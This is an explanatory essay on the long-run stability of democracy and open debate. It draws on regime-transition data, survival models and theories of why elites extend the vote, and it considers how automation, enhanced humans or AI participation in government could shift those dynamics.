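# Whether democracy and open debate would last if AI or enhanced humans changed who governs

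## The question and the terms it needs

Political systems differ in who rules and in how people can remove their rulers, and people disagree about which kind lasts. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote in 2021 that he would bet on democracy receding within the next several centuries. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in their August 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever* that democratically governed market economies suit even a far future of advanced AI and settlements across space.

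### Elections and open debate

A democracy is a system in which citizens choose their rulers, directly or indirectly, in fair elections that are open to most adults and that the rulers can lose. Open debate is the freedom of anyone to criticise rulers and policies in public and to get a hearing before the rulers decide. Many definitions of democracy include open debate. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, requires a reasonably level playing field in speech, media and civil society for a country to count as even an "electoral" democracy. For a "liberal" democracy it also requires a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects equal civil liberties. Combining the two is sensible for an index but less helpful for thinking about new technology, which could damage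 debate without damaging elections, or elections without damaging debate.

Open debate and free elections do not always change together. In the United States in 2025, Nord and colleagues report, freedom of expression and the media fell to its lowest level in 60 years while the scores for elections held steady. The country held no presidential or congressional general election that year, however, so there was little new for the election scores to measure. In the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, debate opened up without free elections. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, then an official at the US State Department, noted in *End of History* (1989) that Mikhail Gorbachev had let people denounce the Soviet system openly but showed little intention of ending the Communist Party's monopoly of power. The case shows that open criticism can exist without free elections, but because the Soviet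 Union dissolved in 1991, it does not show that the arrangement can last.

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is any system in which people cannot vote their rulers out. Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Of the autocracies, 57 were "electoral autocracies", which hold elections that fall short of free and fair. A totalitarian system is an autocracy that also tries to control private life, thought and all organised activity. Fukuyama (1992), in *The End of History and the Last Man*, makes the same distinction between the "military-authoritarian Right" and the "communist-totalitarian Left". Spain under Franco, one of his examples of authoritarian rule, had a market economy.

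### Hollows and pits

Much of the argument about the long run depends on what kind of stability a political system has. A country's political system is like the position of a marble on a hilly surface that someone keeps shaking, where the shaking stands for wars, slumps, coups and the deaths of rulers. The bottom of a hollow is an attractor, a state that the system moves towards from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. An attractor's basin is the set of all points from which the marble would roll to that bottom. A hard enough shake can still throw the marble out of the basin.

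A pit so deep that no shake can throw the marble out is an absorbing state, which the system never leaves once it enters. Even a small yearly chance of entering one adds up over long periods. If a country has a one in a thousand chance each year of falling into such a pit, the probability that it stays out for *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 90% over a century, 37% over a millennium and less than 1% over five thousand years. The country could spend nearly all of that time as a democracy and still almost certainly end up in the pit. Countries do escape from ordinary dictatorships, so entering one does not fix where they end up.

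*Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) defines a basin more strictly, as a set of states that the system is certain never to leave once it enters, and calls any state that is in no basin indeterminate. By that standard, perhaps no real regime has ever been in a basin, since a coup or an invasion is always possible. The looser sense, in which a shock can push a system out of its basin, fits politics better.

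An attractor can also be a repeating cycle rather than a fixed point. In *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (2017), a model of democracy with a four-year time delay settles into a cycle of about 24.5 years once sensitivity to departures from the political standard is high. The model is simplified and its numbers are not a forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that every democratic slump begins a collapse or that every upswing will be permanent.

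Records of past regimes suggest that there are two main kinds of stable regime, autocracy and democracy. *Quantifying the `end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) uses a scale from full autocracy (−10) to full democracy (+10), and finds that regimes at either end almost always keep their score from one time step to the next, while those in the middle do so about 78% of the time. *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (Pirker-Díaz, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) also finds that regimes in between are less stable than democracies or autocracies. If that is right, the idea that all countries drift towards one system is too simple, and a country's starting point matters a good deal. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its model, elites and civil society compete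 to build up strength, and the result is a weak, despotic or inclusive state, depending on how evenly matched the two sides were at the start.

The stability of a given set of institutions can also change over time. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (2026) maps how long countries have stayed near a given set of institutions, and finds that the most stable sets shifted towards full democracy and full autocracy during the twentieth century, as empires and monarchies eroded. Such shifts are the main reason to be careful with historical averages, which describe periods when rulers needed human workers and soldiers. AI could make one type of regime less stable or another more stable.

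Lock-in is the fixing of institutions or values so firmly that they persist for a very long time. One definition collected in *What is lock-in?* requires only that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. Lock-in in this sense is a matter of degree, unlike an absorbing state, which can never be left once entered. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition is narrower. He starts from a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and supposes that this agency is an artificial general intelligence (an AI able to do roughly whatever a human mind can). He calls its values locked in if they do not change over time. The looser definition allows for locked-in democracy, for instance under a constitution that nobody could ever amend or overthrow.

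### Persistence, entry and recovery

"Will democracy last?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether democracy persists once a country has it, whether countries under other systems move towards it, and whether it recovers after a shock damages or destroys it.

The share of countries that are democracies depends on both persistence and entry. The breakdown rate, *b*, is the chance per year that a democracy ends, and the entry rate, *d*, is the chance per year that an autocracy becomes a democracy. If both rates stay constant and apply to every country alike, the share of democracies, *x*, settles where losses equal gains, so *bx* = *d*(1 − *x*) and *x* = *d*/(*b* + *d*). With a breakdown rate of 1% and an entry rate of 2%, two thirds of countries are democracies in the long run, although each democracy lasts only a hundred years on average. Democracy can therefore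 prevail in the world without being permanent in any country. But if *d* falls to zero because dictators have found a way never to lose power, the share falls towards zero even if democracies rarely break down.

Recovery needs separate treatment because the entry rate probably differs among autocracies. A country that lost its democracy five years ago may still have opposition parties, experienced judges and voters who remember how to vote, while a country that has never been a democracy has to build all of these from scratch.

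The counts by Nord and colleagues for 2025 can be sorted roughly along these lines. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic, and in 20 of them the decline soon followed a move towards democracy. Only 18 were becoming more democratic, and 10 of those were "U-turns", countries recovering from a recent decline. Entry without a recent decline to recover from was rarer, with eight cases. The fit is loose because the 44 include autocracies that became harsher, and the counts don't give the rate at which democracies break down. In the same survey, about 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, but few begin, so no single figure can settle the matter.

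### Stable, good, and chosen on reflection

A system's stability doesn't show whether it is better than another, since bad systems can be very stable and good ones can be fragile. Monarchies ruled much of the ancient Near East for thousands of years, but few people take that as an argument for monarchy.

Garfinkel disagrees with Goldstein and Salib less than it seems, because he made a forecast and they are mainly making a recommendation. Garfinkel also thought the loss of democracy would be something to mourn. Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions would steer a society towards better outcomes, and leave open what the best outcomes are. One can accept both the forecast and the recommendation. But the two positions partly conflict, because Goldstein and Salib also hold that several of the forces that have supported democracy will survive the arrival of advanced AI.

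A made-up case in their paper illustrates the difference between permanence and value. A small group with good morals plans to seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The plan has a 20% chance of success, and success would bring half of the best achievable value. Democracy is certain to bring 45%. The seizure is worth only 10% in expectation (a fifth of a half), so democracy is a much better choice, even though a successful seizure would bring slightly more value. The numbers somewhat favor democracy, because they assume that a failed seizure is worth nothing and that democracy never fails. But the method is sound. It multiplies how good a system would be by how likely it is to turn out that way, and gives no credit for permanence itself.

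A system that people would choose on reflection is one they would endorse after hearing the alternatives and arguing about them freely. This differs from a system they currently support, since people can support a regime because it has controlled what they read since childhood, and they can keep a democracy out of habit. Some philosophers, including Toby Ord and William MacAskill, have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what kind of future it wants before it does anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a free society could pause for it. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in two centuries, so a pause of that length would mean suppressing growth. They suggest that liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries through politics and markets.

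Open debate is one of the things people might choose, and also how they would find out what they would choose. A regime that forbids criticism may have real support, but it has destroyed the best evidence of that support.

### The end of history

Fukuyama made the best-known claim that politics has a direction, though it is often misremembered. In his 1989 essay "The End of History?", he suggested that the world might be witnessing the end point of humanity's ideological evolution, with Western liberal democracy as "the final form of human government". By "history" he meant, following the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, a single process in which forms of society replace one another because each has internal contradictions that the next one resolves. Hegel's interpreter Alexandre Kojève had dated the end of that process to 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena and the principles of the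 French Revolution won. Kojève thought that much remained to be done after 1806, such as abolishing slavery and extending the vote, but that nobody could improve on the principles.

Fukuyama's test was whether human life contains any fundamental contradiction that liberalism cannot resolve but some other system could. He argued that fascism had lost its appeal with its military defeat, and that communism was losing its own through economic failure and its leaders' loss of faith. He judged religion and nationalism unlikely to produce a rival with general appeal, though he did not rule out new ideologies.

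Fukuyama argued that the ideal of liberal democracy could not be improved on. He did not claim that events would stop, or that every country would become democratic. He wrote that societies needed only to give up the pretence of representing a higher form of human society than liberalism. He thought Russia and China were unlikely to become liberal in the foreseeable future. In *Have We Reached the End of History?*, the version that the RAND Corporation issued in February 1989, Fukuyama (1989) expected terrorism to continue and thought ethnic and nationalist violence might rise. In his 1992 book, he added that some countries might fall back into theocracy or military dictatorship.

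The book also gives causes. Modern science gives military advantages to states that master it and opens the same economic possibilities to all, so it pushes societies to become more alike. Fukuyama admits that this process leads to capitalism but does not by itself produce democracy, since Meiji Japan and Bismarck's Germany were modern and authoritarian. He explains the step to democracy by the desire for recognition, which is people's wish to have others acknowledge their worth. He argues that equal citizens can satisfy this desire, which neither masters nor slaves could.

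So a country's lapse into dictatorship does not refute Fukuyama's thesis, and neither would a dozen such lapses at once, because the thesis is about ideals. For the same reason, it gives no rate at which democracies break down. But Fukuyama also wrote that the ideal would govern the material world in the long run, which does predict a direction of change. By the count of Nord and colleagues, the share of the world's people living in autocracies rose from 50% in 2005 to 74% in 2025, and China remains a closed autocracy. These facts count against his prediction but do not refute it, because he set no deadline.

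### Who governs

Fukuyama's causes work through human beings, their pride included. Three changes could alter that, and each strains different supports of democracy.

Humans might keep ruling while commanding AIs that do the work and the fighting. Every ruler has a winning coalition, the people whose support he must keep to stay in power. It has normally included soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, but machines might replace them. Rulers have also had reason to make credible commitments, which are promises that others believe because breaking them later would be difficult or would harm the ruler. Elections can serve as one. A ruler has less reason to make such commitments if he has nobody to fear.

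Alternatively, rulers and citizens might themselves become enhanced humans, meaning people with intelligence, lifespans or character that technology has raised well beyond the present range. Goldstein and Salib argue that people who expect to live for millennia have selfish reasons to care about the distant future, but that a dictator with the same prospects could entrench bad policies for far longer. Unequal enhancement would also challenge the idea of equal citizenship, on which Fukuyama's argument from recognition depends.

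AIs might also take part in government as voters, advisers or rulers. Goldstein and Salib point out that if each AI had a vote, whoever could pay for the most computing power could manufacture a majority. A handover is the deliberate transfer of governing decisions from humans to AIs meant to serve human interests. Goldstein and Salib distinguish an AI whose conclusions everyone must obey from one that may only propose policies and defend them in public. The second kind could join open debate but would have no power over the outcome, and they suspect it might struggle to persuade anyone.

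## What two centuries of regime change show

### Five thousand years of autocracy

States have existed for about five thousand years, and autocrats ran nearly all of them for nearly all of that time. Garfinkel's case for expecting democracy to recede begins with this record. A few small states in ancient Greece came close to proper democracy for a couple of centuries, but states with democratic features tended to lose them as they grew or as larger states came to dominate them. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years, with a bad relapse in the middle, and trends of that length sometimes reverse. Witch-hunting, for example, took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in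 democracies than in 2021.

One reader replied that the better comparison is with other social trends that had already run for two centuries, and that nobody had counted how many of those then continued. Christianity and Islam have lasted well over a thousand years, and the spread of states has never reversed. Until someone counted them, the reader would have stayed closer to even odds on whether democracy would last. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database of such trends but cautioned that historians may under-record the short-lived ones, especially in older periods. That bias would make old trends look more durable than they were, so the count would probably overstate democracy's chances of lasting.

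A rule of thumb gives a result close to Garfinkel's. If one knows only that something has lasted 200 years, and assumes that the present is a random moment in its total life, the chance that it lasts another thousand years is 200/1,200, or about 17%. But people know more about democracy than its age. Farming societies account for nearly all of the five thousand years, and if industry changed how often regimes fall, those years are a poor guide to the future. How often each kind of regime has ended since 1800 is more useful evidence.

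### Regimes as a chain of yearly chances

Florian Klimm, a computational biologist, estimated those rates in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*. He used the Polity dataset, which scores countries every year on how they choose their chief executive, what limits that person's power and how openly people can compete for power. The scores run from −10 to +10 and cover 1800 to 2018.

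A Markov chain models something that is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them at random, with chances that depend only on its current state. Here the states are the 21 possible scores, and each step is a year. Klimm estimated each chance essentially by dividing the number of times countries moved from one score to another by the number of years countries spent at the first score. A country at −9, for example, has a 1.9% chance of being at −8 the next year and a 0.2% chance of jumping to +10. Some moves never occurred in the record, so to avoid treating them as impossible, Klimm gave every move a small starting weight before adding the counts.

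If the chances of moving between scores stay fixed, the mix of regimes eventually stabilizes. Countries still change, but as many enter each score as leave it. Klimm takes this steady state as a mathematical version of the end of history. Full democracy, a score of +10, is the most common regime in it but not universal. It accounts for 46% of countries, while partial democracies, with scores from 1 to 9, account for 26% and autocracies for 28%. The paper's conclusion instead gives 49% for full democracies and 26% for autocracies.

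In the projection, the share of autocracies first rises, peaking at 34% of countries in 2063, and full democracies don't outnumber them until 2070. This happens because many countries were partial democracies in 2018, and in the short run partial democracies become autocracies more often than they reach +10. The mix of regimes takes about 400 years to come within one percentage point of the steady state.

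Klimm also simulated 100,000 countries that start at +10, and the median time to become an autocracy was 244 years. For countries that start at −10, the median time to become any kind of democracy was 69 years. The averages are higher, at 337 and 84 years, because a few regimes last a very long time.

### Why the life of autocracies matters so much

As an illustration only, we can put these lifetimes into the earlier two-regime formula. A median life of 244 years means that about 0.28% of democracies end each year, and a median life of 69 years means that about 1% of autocracies do. In a world of 100 countries, changes in the two directions balance when 78 are democracies, because 0.28% of 78 and 1% of 22 are both about 0.22 countries a year, or one change in each direction every four or five years. The long-run share of democracies is their lifetime divided by the sum of the two lifetimes,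 244/(244 + 69).

| Median life of a democracy | Median life of an autocracy | Long-run share of democracies |
|---|---|---|
| 244 years | 69 years | 78% |
| 2,440 years | 69 years | 97% |
| 244 years | 690 years | 26% |
| 244 years | never ends | 0% |

Klimm's 46% is lower than 78% mainly because it counts only countries with the top score. His steady state is 72% democratic if partial democracies are included. The rest of the gap arises because he measures lifetimes from the two ends of the scale. A country that leaves autocracy usually becomes a partial democracy, and many such countries fall back before they reach +10, so the 244-year lifetime doesn't apply to them. Full autocracies are also untypical, making up only 2% of countries in the steady state.

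In the table, making democracies ten times as durable raises their share of countries by 19 percentage points, while making autocracies ten times as durable lowers it by 52. Democracies' share would eventually fall to zero even if only one new autocracy in ten were permanent, because countries that returned to democracy would eventually become autocracies again and face the same risk. The decline would be slow even if no autocracy ever ended. With democracies failing at the rate above, their share would fall from 49% in 2025 (87 of 179 countries) to about 12% after 500 years and about 3% after a thousand.

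Klimm's method could not have detected a permanent autocracy. He gave every move between scores some starting weight, so in his model every score can be reached from every other and no regime is permanent. This is reasonable for describing the past two centuries, but it means his steady state is not evidence against permanent autocracy.

### How firm the rates are

The median life of 244 years is longer than the 219 years of data behind it. Hardly any country has been a democracy for that long, so the figure is an extrapolation from many shorter periods. It also depends on what counts as a democracy. Polity counts the United States as one from about 1800, when most Americans, including all slaves and nearly all women, could not vote.

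Klimm's main result holds up in several checks. Using V-Dem's scores, he again found that countries cluster near the democratic end of the scale, with a sizeable minority near the other end. The result also barely changes when he drops the data before 1850, 1900 or 1950, but this is a weaker test than it seems because every version includes the decades since 1950, when there were far more countries. When he treated twelve countries at the centre of the Arab Spring as if they had become full democracies in 2011, the long-run share of full democracies rose from 46% to 51%. Klimm calls this change moderate, but it came from altering fewer than a hundred of roughly 17,000 country-years.

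He also points out that the past two centuries were unusually good for liberal democracy, probably because incomes rose so much, and that his model therefore probably overstates the chance that a country becomes more democratic. The model treats countries as independent of one another, although regimes changed in clusters in the 1930s and after 1989.

The chain's probabilities also depend only on a country's current score, so a democracy in its first year at +10 has the same prospects as one that has been there for a century. Standard statistical criteria favoured this assumption over the alternatives, but they penalise complexity, and a chain based on the last two years' scores would need about 8,800 separate probabilities instead of 420. Researchers who test directly whether a democracy's age matters usually find that it does.

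### Income and age

Income is the best-known predictor of whether a democracy survives. *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, by Adam Przeworski, Michael Alvarez and colleagues (1996), studied regimes between 1950 and 1990. It found that a democracy could expect to last about eight years in the poorest countries, with incomes under $1,000 per head, and about a hundred years at incomes between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in the mid-1970s, at about $6,000. In their account, wealth protects existing democracies but does little to create new ones. David Epstein, Robert Bates and colleagues (2006) disputed the claim about new democracies in *Democratic Transitions*. They separated partial from full democracies and found that higher income also makes countries more likely to leave autocracy. If they are right, economic growth raises the long-run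 share of democracies much more than it would by lowering the breakdown rate alone, because it also raises the entry rate.

In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that recent losses of democracy are about what one should expect, because the surge of democratisation in the late twentieth century included many countries with low incomes and young institutions. His draft *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) uses survival models, which estimate how the yearly risk of an event varies with a country's characteristics. When democracy is measured by Polity's scores, doubling a country's income cuts the risk of breakdown by about a third, and growth and a long democratic history reduce it further. Leaving aside foreign occupation, no democracy in his data had failed with an income above about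 $26,000 per head or after lasting more than 52 years.

The models have predicted with mixed success. Treisman fitted a simple version, with only income and the strength of the state, to data up to 1999 and used it to predict how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. It correctly predicted the 22 failures counted using Polity's scores, but predicted only 19 of the 40 counted using V-Dem's. Adding growth and each country's democratic history raised the V-Dem prediction to 46.

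Treisman's estimates for the United States are small but vary widely. The yearly risk of ceasing to be a democracy is 0.04% by Polity's definition and 0.07% by V-Dem's. The risk of losing the rating "free" from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, is 0.6%. A fourth dataset, which records only whether countries meet certain electoral thresholds, gives 0.00002%, so the highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest. A constant yearly risk of 0.04% adds up to about 4% over a century, and one of 0.6% to about 45%. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. He puts more weight on comparisons, such as his finding that Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States in 2018, though that ratio falls to 62 when he drops three variables from the model.

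### What has happened since

Events have since tested these estimates. Polity's team rated the United States below its threshold for democracy in 2020, but Treisman rejected that rating as inconsistent with the team's stated criteria. V-Dem's 2025 data, which are harder to dismiss, show the country's score for liberal democracy falling from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly observations since 1789 show a larger drop. The uncertainty range for the new score, 0.51 to 0.62, is well below the old score.

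This does not refute Treisman's estimate for V-Dem's definition, because V-Dem still counts the United States as an electoral democracy. But Nord and colleagues no longer count it as a liberal democracy, though they mark it as a borderline case. In Treisman's data, the richest country to stop being a liberal democracy was Poland in 2016, with an income of about $25,000 per head, and the longest-standing was Portugal in 2020, after 44 years. In 2018 the United States had an income of $55,000 per head and had been a liberal democracy for 50 years. A democracy's wealth and age evidently protect its elections better than its courts, legislature and press.

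Treisman's model partly accounts for recent events, because it includes a country's current democracy score. The American score for electoral democracy fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025. By his coefficient, a fall of that size makes breakdown three to four times as likely, which would still leave the risk under 0.3% a year. That estimate seems too low, since the model omits political polarisation, which many observers of American politics worry about most. Treisman left it out because he found no reliable measure of it across countries and periods.

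The world figures also look worse than when he wrote. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies in 2025, down from a peak of 95 in 2016, and liberal democracies have fallen from 45 in 2009 to 31. The average level of democracy across countries is back to where it was in 1995. When countries are weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level, largely because India and other populous countries have become less democratic. V-Dem's steering committee, releasing the same data, stressed that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

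Some researchers doubt that part of the decline is real. V-Dem relies heavily on the judgement of country experts, and according to *Global challenges to democracy*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that these experts may have become stricter over time. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agreed that more objective evidence shows a smaller problem, since recent rulers have not entrenched themselves more effectively than earlier ones. Stricter judgement could explain small changes in scores, but it is a less persuasive explanation for a drop as large as the American one, because several experts would all have had to become much stricter within a single year.

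### Once decline begins

A low average risk can hide a high risk for countries already in trouble, so *How democracies prevail* (Boese-Schlosser, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) divides survival into two stages, avoiding decline and averting breakdown once decline has begun. Democracies have mostly avoided decline since 1900, though less well in recent decades. Of those that began to decline, only one in five averted breakdown. Richer democracies were less likely to begin a decline but no more likely to survive one. Strong courts and a history of strong democratic institutions did help democracies survive a decline.

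In Treisman's model, the chance of democracy breaking down in the United States is a fraction of 1% a year, but four in five of the democracies that Boese-Schlosser and colleagues observed in decline broke down. Neither figure fits the United States well. Treisman's comes mostly from years in which rich democracies were not declining, and few of the declining democracies in the other study were as rich or as old as the United States.

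The one-in-five figure also depends partly on how the dataset defines a decline. Nord and colleagues explain that yearly falls count as an episode only if they add up to more than 0.1 on the electoral index. The sample therefore leaves out democracies that stop a decline before it reaches that threshold.

In the 2026 survey, 28 of the 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic had been democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those democracies had already broken down. More may follow, since eight of the 13 that remain democracies were added to the list only in the past two years. But the list excludes Brazil, Poland and Botswana, which reversed their decline before breaking down and now count as democratising.

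Recovery can be temporary. Of the ten countries recovering from a decline, five reversed course before democracy broke down, and Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia restored it soon after a breakdown. But by 2025 Zambia had slipped back into autocracy. Kaufman (2025) describes the experience of several such countries as troubling, and includes the United States because a second and more damaging round of attacks on democratic institutions, under Donald Trump, followed Joe Biden's presidency. When a would-be autocrat loses an election, his party and voters remain. A recovery that lasts four years does little to raise the long-run share of democracies.

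### When the causes change

Every country in the data behind these rates needed people to run its army and economy. If rulers' dependence on people helped democracies survive or helped bring down autocracies, the rates will change when that dependence ends, and we can't estimate by how much from data covering 1800 to 2025.

Treisman reviews several explanations for why richer democracies are less likely to fail. One is that development produces educated and connected citizens who are harder to control and better able to resist a power grab. If so, income is a proxy for what citizens can do, and a country whose wealth came from machines could be very rich and still lack citizens able to protect its democracy. Oil states are the nearest existing comparison, because their rulers can live off mineral revenue without bargaining with taxpayers. In the Freedom House data, which begin in the 1970s,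 democracies with more oil and gas income were more likely to fail, but the other datasets show no clear effect.

Income is also hard to separate from the strength of the state, since the two rise and fall together almost everywhere. When Treisman adds measures of state capacity, inequality and oil income, the effect of income is no longer statistically significant. Past data therefore cannot show whether a democracy would become safer or more dangerous if its government became much more capable while its citizens became less useful to it.

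The rate of entry into democracy is the more worrying unknown, because the long-run share of democracies depends strongly on how long autocracies last. Autocracies since 1800 have ended through revolts, mutinies, lost wars, succession crises and bargains with the opposition, and Klimm's figure of 69 years averages over all of these. Technologies that might make autocracy permanent would do so by preventing such endings, and an average cannot show which kinds matter most. Finding that out requires a theory of why rulers give up power, such as the model by Lukas Buchheim and Robert Ulbricht, which derives the rates of regime change from the choices of rulers and the people who might revolt against them.

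## Why rulers share power: the threat of revolt and the value of workers

### Promises that the rich would not keep

During the nineteenth century, most Western countries gave the vote to people who had never had it, and the people already in power had to agree. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites agreed because they feared revolution. Promising the poor money would not have been enough to prevent one, because the poor had no reason to think the payments would continue.

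In their model, the rich rule and set taxes, while the poor majority cannot vote but can revolt. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, calls this ability de facto power, meaning power that people have because they can act together, whatever the law says. The rich must therefore leave the poor well enough off to keep them from revolting.

In the simplest version, a revolt always succeeds but permanently destroys a share *d* of the economy's output. If the rich receive a share *r* of output, the poor have 1 − *r* now and would have 1 − *d* after taking everything that was left, so they gain from a revolt when *r* > *d*. For example, if the rich receive 60% and a revolt destroys 30%, the poor would go from 40% of the original output to 70%. The rich could prevent this by handing over 30% of output every year, which they would prefer to losing everything.

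But the threat of revolt comes and goes. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) points out that the poor have least to lose from revolt in recessions. Suppose revolt is feasible in only one year out of ten. In the other nine years the rich have no reason to pay, and the poor know it. Even if the rich gave up their whole income every year that revolt was feasible, the poor would average only 46% of output over the long run (40% plus a tenth of 60%). That is far less than 70%, so unless the poor care mostly about the current year, they should revolt while they can.

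Extending the vote solves this problem because the median voter, the person in the middle when voters are ranked by income, then decides taxes in quiet years as well as in crises. The poor can therefore expect transfers to continue after the threat of revolt has passed. The commitment is credible because, as Goldstein and Salib note, taking the vote back requires either broad consent or a coup.

In this model, the rich extend the vote when the threat of revolt is serious but temporary, so a constant threat may do less for democracy than an occasional one. If revolt were feasible every other year, the rich could raise the poor's average to 70% through crisis payments alone and keep all political power. They would not have to pay anything if revolt were never feasible.

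*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) offers one reason why the threat of revolt fades. In its model, people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and they gradually get used to the loss. The opportunity for revolt lasts roughly (1/*g*) × ln(*L*/*m*) years, where *L* is the size of the loss, *m* is the smallest loss that would still make people take part, and *g* is the speed at which they adapt. Using estimates from research on happiness, Ova puts this at four to nine years. The supporting examples are the revolutions of 1789, 1917, 1979 and 1989. Because all of these succeeded, they cannot show how often similar shocks led to no revolution.

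Democracy may also redistribute less than the model implies. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that it does not consistently reduce after-tax inequality. Where it does redistribute heavily, the rich have a motive to overthrow it, and Acemoglu and Robinson concluded in a 2001 paper that very unequal societies may alternate between democracy and dictatorship.

### How outsiders judge a regime's strength

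*Dynamics of Political Systems* (Buchheim and Ulbricht, 2015) explains why revolts happen by assuming that only the rulers know how weak they are. If everyone knew, the rulers could always prevent a revolt by conceding just in time.

Their model divides people into insiders, who share political power, and outsiders, who do not. Insiders can make up any share of the population, from a single dictator to everyone. A revolt succeeds with probability *v* × *h*(*s*), where *v* is the regime's vulnerability, *s* is the share of the population that joins the revolt, and *h* rises with *s*. In each period, the insiders learn *v* and decide how many outsiders, if any, to admit to power. The remaining outsiders use this decision to judge how vulnerable the regime is, then choose individually whether to revolt. If the revolt succeeds, those who took part become the new insiders, so outsiders gain nothing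 by leaving it to others.

Admitting some outsiders to power turns potential rebels into insiders, but it also shows everyone else that the rulers are worried. A small reform makes the rulers' position worse, because it shows their weakness and leaves nearly all their opponents outside. Rulers therefore make either large concessions or none. Buchheim and Ulbricht cite research on the emancipation of Russia's serfs, which found that a half-hearted reform can encourage rebellion.

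Revolts, by contrast, produce narrow regimes. Rulers who expected a large revolt that would probably succeed would have reformed first, so when they do not reform, outsiders conclude that the regime is probably strong. Only the most discontented then risk revolting, and if they win, they form a small ruling group. In the simplest version of the model, with one illustrative set of numbers, regimes created by revolt include at most about 22% of the population, those created by reform include at least about 87%, and no change of regime produces one in between.

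Outsiders also judge a regime's strength by its past. Each year without a revolt or reform makes the regime look stronger, so fewer people are willing to challenge it and the rulers have less reason to reform. After a change of regime, people know the government was recently weak, so further changes become more likely. Political change therefore comes in bursts. This is one reason a regime's age should affect its chance of changing, but Klimm's chain of yearly probabilities leaves age out.

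In this model, an old autocracy rarely reforms. If it ends, it usually ends in a revolt, and another autocracy replaces it. Democracy tends to arrive indirectly, after a revolt starts a turbulent period and one of the weak governments that follow decides to share power. Buchheim and Ulbricht note that this fits political scientist Terry Lynn Karl's 1990 observation that no stable South American democracy had come from a mass revolution.

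Over the long run, most regimes in the model are either very narrow or very broad, and changes of regime tend to lead to one extreme or the other. Broad regimes last because few people remain outside to revolt. Individual autocrats fall more often than broad regimes do, but autocracy lasts because their successors are usually autocrats too. Buchheim and Ulbricht chose one of the model's parameters so that the balance between autocracies and democracies would roughly match history, so that balance is not a result of the model, though the clustering at the two extremes is.

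Buchheim and Ulbricht compared the model with data on 175 countries from 1919 to 2004, which contain 251 revolts and 97 reforms. On a scale of democracy from 0 to 1, a revolt lowered a country's score by 0.06 on average and a reform raised it by 0.39. These results match the model partly because of how the events were defined. A constitutional change counted as a reform only if the score rose, and revolts included cases in which the army removed a leader, which few people would expect to produce democracy. Revolts and reforms became rarer as regimes aged, but the trend was statistically significant only for reforms. The evidence for the two peaks is stronger, since the studies by Klimm and by Pirker-Díaz and colleagues also found that regimes in the middle are the least stable.

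Most of the evidence that fear of revolt led rulers to extend the vote comes from studies other than Buchheim and Ulbricht's. They cite work by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen on Europe between 1820 and 1938, and by Aidt and Raphaël Franck on Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832.

### The valley between industry and automation

These models don't explain why democracy spread when it did. Garfinkel, drawing on Acemoglu and Robinson's wider work, argues that industrialization gave elites less reason to fear democracy and made it more dangerous for them to refuse it.

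In farming societies most wealth was land. Poor farmers could divide an estate among themselves and keep farming it, so landowners had good reason to fear what voters would demand. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial employers also gain from an educated workforce, so some of what voters want, such as public schools, benefits the rich. Industry also brought workers together in cities, where they could organise more easily. Governments came to rely on mass armies, so men could refuse to serve unless they gained political rights. With long supply chains, unrest in one place could stop production in many others.

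Garfinkel expects full automation to undo most of this. Once machines do all the work, strikes and resistance to conscription would no longer put pressure on anyone, and schools would no longer make the rich richer. Most people would live on welfare and a few on investments. Voters would probably demand more redistribution, because the gap between them would be larger and nobody could say that the rich had earned their income by working. He describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and widespread automation, where conditions happen to suit democracy. He cautions that such theories are hard to confirm and that this one leaves many historical cases unexplained.

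The argument depends partly on what kind of property becomes valuable. Garfinkel thinks redistribution would be simpler in an automated economy, which would give owners more to fear from voters. The political scientist Carles Boix expects the opposite in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), arguing that people can use digital know-how almost anywhere, so governments will struggle to control it and its owners can safely tolerate democracy.

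Both views could be right at different stages. While software and rare skills earn most of the money, owners can threaten to leave. But in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect the scarce resource under full automation to be physical machinery, mainly computing hardware and robots, whose share of income would rise towards 100%. An owner can choose where to build a data centre but cannot easily move it afterwards, so Garfinkel's view seems more likely in a fully automated economy.

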